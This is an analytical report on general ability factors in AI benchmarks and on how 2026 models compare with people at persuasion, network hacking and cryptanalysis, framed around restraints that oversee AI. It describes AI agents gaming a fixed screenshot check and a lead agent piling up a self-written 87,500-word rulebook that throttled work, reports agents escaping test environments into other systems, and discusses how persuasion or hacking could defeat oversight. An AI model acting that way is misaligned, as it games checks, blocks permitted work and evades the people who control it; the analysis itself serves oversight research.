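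A single number therefore loses little information when used to rank models, but more when used to predict one particular skill. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models, using scores from the same firm as Zhu's. That leaves 25% unexplained on average. On a test with that much unexplained, if all models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, models with equal general ability ($g$) would still have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two such models would differ by 10 points or more about half the time. Some of that difference would be luck in the test, and the rest would be a real difference in skill.

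Even with numbers as good as these, the company that planned to stop relying on human approval at an overall score of 80 could badly misjudge how persuasive a particular model was.

### Why would scores rise together?

A general factor summarizes correlations, and many causes can produce it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a real capacity that causes people or machines to do well on tests. Factor analysis finds the regularity but can't establish that a single capacity produces it.

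Release date is one possible cause. Suppose that skill at chess and skill at poetry are unrelated among models that come out in the same month, but that developers improve both every year. If we compare models from several years, the newer ones will be better at both. With equal trends and equal spread in the two skills, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{T^2}{T^2 + S^2}$$

where $T$ is the standard deviation due to the trend over time and $S$ is the standard deviation among models of the same age. If $T$ is twice $S$, the correlation is 0.8, about the average that Zhu found, even though being good at chess does nothing for a model's poetry. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point about real benchmarks. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period tend to have higher correlations.

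Zhu subtracted from each score the part that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data are compatible with no effect. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. Release date probably explains a good part of the general factor, but a large factor remained in both cases.

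Size is another possible cause. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. Kearns predicted each model's scores from its size and removed the predicted part. The average correlation between tasks then fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human level, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six afterwards.

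Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but his evidence does not quite show this. The largest factor's share was 72% in the ordinary analysis and 41% in his preferred one, which took account of size and also transformed the scores to allow for tests on which models were guessing or getting nearly everything right. The share was also 41% when he transformed the scores without taking account of size. The fall in the correlations is better evidence that size matters, but it suggests that size explains only part of the pattern.

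Newer and larger models are better at many things, as Zhu points out, so the effects of date and size are not errors. Whether to use a figure that includes them depends on the question. Someone asking whether models in three years will be better at most tasks should include the trend. An overseer choosing between two models released this month should remove it, because the trend doesn't show which of the two is the better hacker.

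The correlation that remains after these adjustments need not come from one capacity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. For example, if there were 100 independent abilities and each test used a random 50 of them equally, two tests would share about 25, and their correlation would be about 25/50, or 0.5. This is about the correlation we see in people, and the example produces it without any general ability. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that skills help each other develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history.

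Krakauer points out that AI models are not independent samples in the way that people taking a test roughly are, because companies train them on much of the same internet text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Krakauer also found that the largest component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later models, after companies began to release models trained to reason at length. That would be consistent with abilities becoming less correlated when developers pursue them separately, but this is weak evidence because the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four.

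The reason skills improve together matters most when somebody tries to change one skill without changing the rest. A company might remove material about hacking from a model's training data to keep it bad at hacking. If all skills came from one capacity, the model might learn to hack anyway, or the company might have to make it worse at everything. If skills merely happened to improve together, removing the material could work, but the same test scores are compatible with both outcomes.

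None of this shows whether AI abilities will cross a superhuman threshold at the same time, because correlations don't measure how high scores are. If every model scored exactly 30 points more on a hacking test than on a persuasion test, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but models would still reach any given score on the hacking test first.

### Epoch AI's single scale

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models have often not been tested on the same ones. The method addresses this by linking an old model and a new one through a third model that shares a benchmark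 with each.

Their formula gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores change around that point. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 88%, and one unit below, about 12%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores.

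The formula works well considering how simple it is. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. It assumes that a single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose the assumption for simplicity. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on one that involved images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

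In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in models' benchmark scores. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark and captured about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called this component "Claudiness".

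Burnham describes two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, as in the common-core argument, improving one ability improves all the others. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve many at once because customers want models that can do many things. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

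The gap may not last. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Claude models were still unusually good at software engineering for their general score. But the two newest models' mathematics scores were within a point of their general scores. This could mean that progress in some skills eventually improves others, or that Anthropic started working more on mathematics. We can't determine which from the scores alone.

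In the contingent world, overseers should closely watch what companies are training their models to do. Real models could easily lie between the two worlds, with some skills closely linked and others almost separate.

The index can also miss the kind of system that threatens one restraint. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but these can't show which skill is improving fastest. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Two lines that rise together on the chart are therefore not evidence that the skills improved together. The indices can still show that a model is unusually good at software engineering for its general ability.

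### Are the important skills in the tests?

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures whether a model can persuade people. The closest are the conversations with simulated customers, but the model's job is to help the customer while following company policy, which is quite different from persuading a guard to break a rule. Coding and command-line tasks overlap with hacking, since a hacker needs both skills, but completing them does not require breaking into somebody else's computer.

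The older studies are no better in this respect. Ilić and Gignac included questions about computer security, but these were multiple-choice questions that they averaged with ones on marketing, global facts and miscellaneous knowledge. Kearns notes that his puzzles don't assess safety. The one called "Web of lies" is a logic puzzle that doesn't ask the model to deceive anybody.

The general index has the same gap. Epoch AI states that the benchmarks behind it include almost no cybersecurity tests, and it had to add 34 such benchmarks to build its separate cybersecurity index. A factor is general only across the tests used to calculate it, so the largest factor and the ranking of the models might have been different if Epoch AI had started with mostly hacking and persuasion benchmarks.

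There are now enough hacking benchmarks to compare many models, but none of these studies tested persuasion, so they don't show its loading on $g$. If the loading is 0.9, a general score would be a useful warning, but if it is 0.3, the general score would explain only 9% of the variation between models. Researchers could find out by giving the same persuasion test to several dozen models released at about the same time and comparing the results with the models' general scores. Burnham suggests a similar check for any unusual skill, though he warns that it is hard for outsiders to know which skills are unusual for a model when they haven't seen its training data.

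## Do those abilities pass the human level together?

Abilities that rise together can still pass the human level at very different points in general progress. In an invented example, two skills each gain 10 points for every unit of general progress, and the human level on both is 60. Skill A starts at 40 and reaches the human level after two units, while skill B starts at 10 and reaches it after five.

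| General progress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Skill B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

Skill A reaches the human level after 2 units and skill B after 5, when A is already 30 points above it. Yet the correlation between the two skills is 1, because B's score is always 30 points below A's.

More generally, suppose that skill $i$ starts at $a_i$ and gains $b_i$ points per unit of progress, and that the human level for it is $h_i$. It reaches that level when general progress equals

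$$g_i = \frac{h_i - a_i}{b_i}$$

Any two skills that follow this pattern have a correlation of 1, whatever their starting points, rates and human levels. They cross the human level together only if the fraction is the same for both. If skill B gained 25 points per unit instead of 10, it would cross at 2 units, like A. If it gained more than 25, it would cross first despite starting behind.

The large general factor in AI test scores therefore doesn't show whether these abilities pass the human level together. It is calculated from standardised scores, which would be identical for A and B at every step of the example, and the calculation doesn't use the human level.

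How long a gap of 3 units lasts depends on the speed of progress. At one unit a year, it lasts three years, but if progress were ten times faster, it would last less than four months.

### The jaggedness index

To study crossings, we have to compare models with people. Morris and colleagues do this with what they call a jaggedness profile. For each task $i$, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the average score $\mu_i$ of a group of people, and divide by that group's standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The result is a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They then cut off extreme values at a limit $C$, such as 3:

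$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The limit stops one very large lead from outweighing everything else, and it prevents infinite values on tasks that no person can do. If human scores follow a bell curve, a limit of 3.1 corresponds to the best person in a thousand.

The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these z-scores across all $N$ tasks, where $\bar z'$ is their average:

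$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar z'\right)^2}$$

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students in the United States. Morris and colleagues use a human average of 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above that average. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations lower.

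| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. That is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82).

Mathematics and visual reasoning both improved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but they did not pass the human average together. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already far above that average in mathematics but still below it in visual reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro was above it in both. The two abilities became more even because visual reasoning improved by about 1.5 standard deviations and mathematics by only 0.3.

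### What the index leaves out

Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues chose these to explain the method, not to recommend the tests. The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The mathematics group consists of people good enough to enter a selective competition, whereas the group for the visual puzzles represents people in general. If adults in general averaged 1 correct answer in the competition, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both numbers are invented), Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 8 standard deviations ahead in mathematics. The limit would cut this to 3, and the model's index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

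The tests also have a maximum score. A model that answered every question correctly on both would be 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.57 above it in visual reasoning. Its index would be 0.47, so it would count as somewhat jagged even though it could not have scored higher on either test.

The index weights every task equally. If a system is exactly at the human average on nine skills and 3 standard deviations above it on the tenth, its index is 0.9, whether the tenth skill is hacking or chess. The index is also 0.9 if the system is 3 standard deviations *below* the human average at hacking. An overseer would want to know which of these systems was on the network, but couldn't find out from the index alone.

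The index also does not show whether a skill has passed the human level. Suppose the human standard deviation in the example of skills A and B is 20 points. A is always 30 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, ahead of B, and the index is 0.75 before either skill reaches the human level, after only A has, and after both have. The index begins to fall at 8 units of progress, when A reaches the limit of 3. At 11 units, B reaches the limit and the index is 0, although the skills are still 30 points apart. A falling index may therefore mean that weak skills are catching up, or only that strong skills have reached the limit.

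For choosing restraints, the profile is more useful than the index, and more useful still without the limit. A system 3 standard deviations better than the average person at hacking is roughly as good as the best person in a thousand, and a company could perhaps hire someone that good to defend its network. If the system is 10 standard deviations better, there may be nobody good enough to hire.

### How far apart have the crossings been?

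For some abilities, the date when AI passed the human level is known, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues collected many of these dates in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, but they needed days of computing and experts had to translate the problems for them. In 2025 a successor worked in ordinary language, kept to the time limit and reached the gold-medal standard.

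Other skills were still far below the human level. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the visual puzzles above, people succeeded in 62% of their attempts, while the leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. According to a 2026 figure, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

Margondai and colleagues find that where AI passes experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or beating them in only one or two years. That supports the narrow-range argument for single skills, but not a single crossing date for all skills. Computers had already overtaken people at multiplying long numbers by 1950, and robots still can't do most household chores, so the crossing dates span more than seventy years.

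That range probably overstates the problem for restraints, since neither multiplication nor housework would help an AI much in escaping from a data centre. Persuasion and hacking, which would help more, could be closer together. Many of the figures also date from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence of the order in which abilities passed the human level than of the gaps that remain.

The human side of such comparisons can also be misleading. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult medical cases, compared with an average of 20% for 21 physicians. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The system did better than doctors working alone from memory, but the study did not show whether it would do better than a hospital, where doctors can consult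 specialists and look things up. An overseer of an AI system usually has similar help.

### Profiles with more skills

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues built a broader profile in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026) to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. They gathered about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question requires each of 18 mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the rest into eight, because hard questions tend to require several abilities at once. They then used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's level on each ability from the questions the AI got right and wrong.

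These are the averages for six models from Google and OpenAI:

| Ability | Estimated level | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowing facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition (understanding people) | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (remembering events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
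| Instrumental reasoning (using actions and objects to get results) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (keeping track of unseen objects) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

All six models had similar strengths and weaknesses, and the differences between abilities were much larger than those between models. These real data show the same pattern as skills A and B. Ranking the models only against one another would hide most of the unevenness, because they share it. The clearest exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best model only 2.37.

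The profile can't show which abilities have passed the human level, because Prunty and colleagues have not yet given the questions to people. They also define the levels separately for each ability, so a 4 in social cognition and a 4 in planning need not be equally impressive. The gap between the top and bottom of the table, 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for object permanence, may also be misleading. The models answered 59% of the questions that required factual knowledge and 46% of those that required object permanence, which is a much smaller difference. The statistical model also had trouble separating object permanence from other abilities.

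Most of the tests were text-based, and the models had no tools. A simple program that records where things are could largely make up for poor object permanence, so a deployed system may have different strengths and weaknesses from the model alone.

### "Jagged AGI"

Benchmarks cover only the skills that somebody has thought to test. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultant study, tested Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, less formally by giving it large, open-ended jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition and calls it Jagged AGI.

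Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games that worked on the first try. He also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

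Fable 5.2's weaknesses were clearer when Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the resulting website, but the first version was dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The explanations of the poems were confident but did not take into account what Auden had written about them. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

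A Chinese news report, 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes Mollick's longest test. Teams of AI agents running on Fable 5.2 built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, but the quality varied and some ideas were repetitive. Three teams had separately made a whirlwind of animals, using reindeer, manta rays and storks. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. The agents made this a contest in which each new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, and the teams soon learned to improve only those 12 views. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and output had fallen from hundreds of new worlds a day to about a dozen. It recovered to more than 30 a day after Mollick had an outside team of agents review the process.

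The same problem occurred with a research paper. Fable 5.2 responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and cut nothing, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

In these tests, the model's abilities were uneven within each job. It did the coding and research at or near an expert's level but was worse than an expert at judging whether the result was good. A profile that listed only coding, research and writing would not have shown this gap.

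The evidence is informal. Mollick had no comparison group of people doing the same jobs, and his standard ranged from expert filmmakers to MBA students. He also admits that his vague instruction to polish the worlds started the trouble with the rulebook, and many human organisations have produced worse rulebooks. Easier jobs might have revealed less. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the model not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but sees a difference on hard, complex or long tasks.

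"Jagged AGI" does not mark a particular level of ability either. Mollick, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), applied the term in April 2025 to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were much weaker than Fable 5.2. His definition of AGI also explicitly excludes interacting with other people, so a system could fully meet it and be either very bad or very good at persuading a guard to open a door.

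## How do today's systems compare with people at persuasion and at hacking?

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are better than skilled people at persuading strangers by text, and they can break into simulated company networks without human help. Overseers have reason to watch both skills, because an AI could use persuasion to get around restraints that depend on people's judgment and hacking to get around those that depend on computers. It is hard to say which skill is further ahead, because researchers measure persuasion by how far people's opinions move and hacking by which tasks a model solves, and nobody knows how to convert one measure into the other.

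### AI against ordinary persuaders

In most persuasion experiments, people rate how much they agree with a statement, discuss it by text with a persuader, and then rate it again.

In an early comparison between AI and people, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some of the debaters received personal information about their opponents. When GPT-4 had this information, the people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another person. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

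The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It had 900 participants, and the increase with personal information was 81.2%, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). This is an increase in odds, so if a human debater had a 50% chance of winning more agreement, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success so that they would try hard. Volunteers took a quiz while a persuader steered them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than the paid persuaders in both cases, so its advantage did not depend on arguing for the right answer.

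Other early studies had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The results depended heavily on the model, topic and format. For example, conversations were more persuasive than single messages.

Newer models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models from 2025 and found all of them more persuasive than people and real campaign advertisements, although some of its figures for people came from an earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive. Grok 4 came last when people rated their agreement on a scale, but it beat GPT-4.1 on a yes-or-no measure, so which of two models is more persuasive can depend on how persuasion is measured.

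### AI against experts

The largest comparison with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they moved opinions by an average of about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

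| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
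| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last row compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. The others use an average across experiments.)

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. The coaching tool showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have said instead. After using it, they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which may have been chance. The researchers also estimated the individual effects of 275 people, made up of ordinary people, tournament performers and debaters, and none was reliably more persuasive than the average AI.

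The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

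Overseers could therefore weaken a persuasive AI system by limiting how much and how quickly it writes. This would remove its lead over the best debaters but would not make the system harmless. The slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as an ordinary person did.

The fourth experiment used real money because people can change a rating on a screen without giving anything up. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, they raised 6.6 pence more per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more.

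Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about elections but less so about restraints that rely on human approval, because a person needs to stay persuaded only long enough to approve a dangerous action.

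### Does persuasiveness come from size or training?

Overseers could predict a model's persuasiveness from its size or general score if larger and generally better models were always more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) provides the best evidence on size. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The study compared the models with one another rather than with human persuaders. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. About two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

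Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, using ten times as much computing power to build the model added 1.8 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, it added only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although those two were probably much larger.

The clearest example comes from two versions of GPT-4o of the same size. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Across all the models, ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, so a 3.5-point gain from size alone would take about 160 times the computing power. OpenAI had changed the later stages of the model's training, but outsiders don't know how.

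The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the persuader choose the reply with the highest prediction from at least 12. This added 2.3 points for models with freely available weights. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, which had taken roughly 50 times as much computing power to build. Company models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

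Telling a model to use facts and evidence also raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Personal information about the person being persuaded added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given Salvi's result with GPT-4. The set-ups differed, but the later study was far larger, so its small effect is probably a better guide to current risks. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

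This weakens the predictability claim. A company could make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, and perhaps without intending to. A model with a modest general score may still be a strong persuader, because someone may have trained it for persuasion. But the study did not measure how strongly persuasion loads on the general factor, because it compared persuasiveness with model size rather than with scores on other tests. The newest models it tested date from the first half of 2025.

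### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can hack. Many of its tests are self-contained problems in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI summarises the results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Based on its testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

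These time horizons have grown quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, but it revised this to every 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May 2026. The first rate would multiply the time horizon by almost 3 in a year, and the second by almost 6. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

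AISI's hacking tests had become too easy to measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's ability. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The completion times for human experts are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

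The institute's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. But the network was small and undefended, and the attacker already had a way in.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

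Gradual improvement can look like a sudden leap from no successes to nothing but successes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 72% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, since real models can often recover from mistakes. Still, overseers who watch only for completed attacks may get little warning.

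In the Zero Energy test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a real, well-defended company. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

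Safeguards on the leading models may not keep this ability scarce for long. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, was only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

There is also evidence from outside simulations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most such cases in the summer of 2026 involved only basic methods.

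Defenders can use AI too, so the capability gap need not grow as fast as the models' skill. Software makers have fixed flaws at record rates, and as of September 2026 nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. But Martin also reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A company that lets an AI agent change its security settings, for instance, has to worry about the agent's mistakes, while an attacker has much less to lose from a failed attempt.

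### Finding flaws in cryptography

Breaking into a network usually means exploiting mistakes in how people wrote or set up software. In 2026, AI systems also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data, which takes a different skill, closer to mathematical research.

One of the weaknesses was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anybody has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They included Leo Ducas, who is featured in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

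Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance, mostly about organising the work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed for an attack fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real data.

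HAWK allows an unusually direct comparison with skilled people, because specialists had looked for flaws in the same scheme and missed the one the model found. The comparison still isn't fair, because nobody recorded how many hours the specialists spent, and Anthropic reported its best results in the most detail. On several other algorithms, the model found only small improvements.

Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The model took about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. If AI systems can produce work several times faster than people can check it, overseers will have to leave some of it unchecked, slow the systems down or rely on other AI systems to check it.

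On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies had told the US government and withheld their methods. They also moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

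The statement omits the names of the algorithms, the cost of the work and how much the researchers contributed, so readers can't tell from it how far ahead of human cryptographers the models are. But two companies made such discoveries separately, so they probably weren't the result of one lucky run. The findings also matter for restraints on AI, because overseers use cryptography to control who can log in to a system and to check that commands came from them.

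### Why the two skills have no common scale

One possible common scale is Morris and colleagues' method, which counts how many human standard deviations a model is above the human average, but it gives a strange result for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect any real differences in persuasiveness among the elite debaters, so for one calculation they assumed a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the figure for all their groups combined. With that assumption, AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters is between 6 and 7 standard deviations, and it would be even more if the debaters' true spread were smaller.

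The AI moved the average opinion by only 13 points out of 100, so its lead of 6 standard deviations does not mean it can persuade anyone of anything. The lead looks so large because the debaters were all about equally good at this task.

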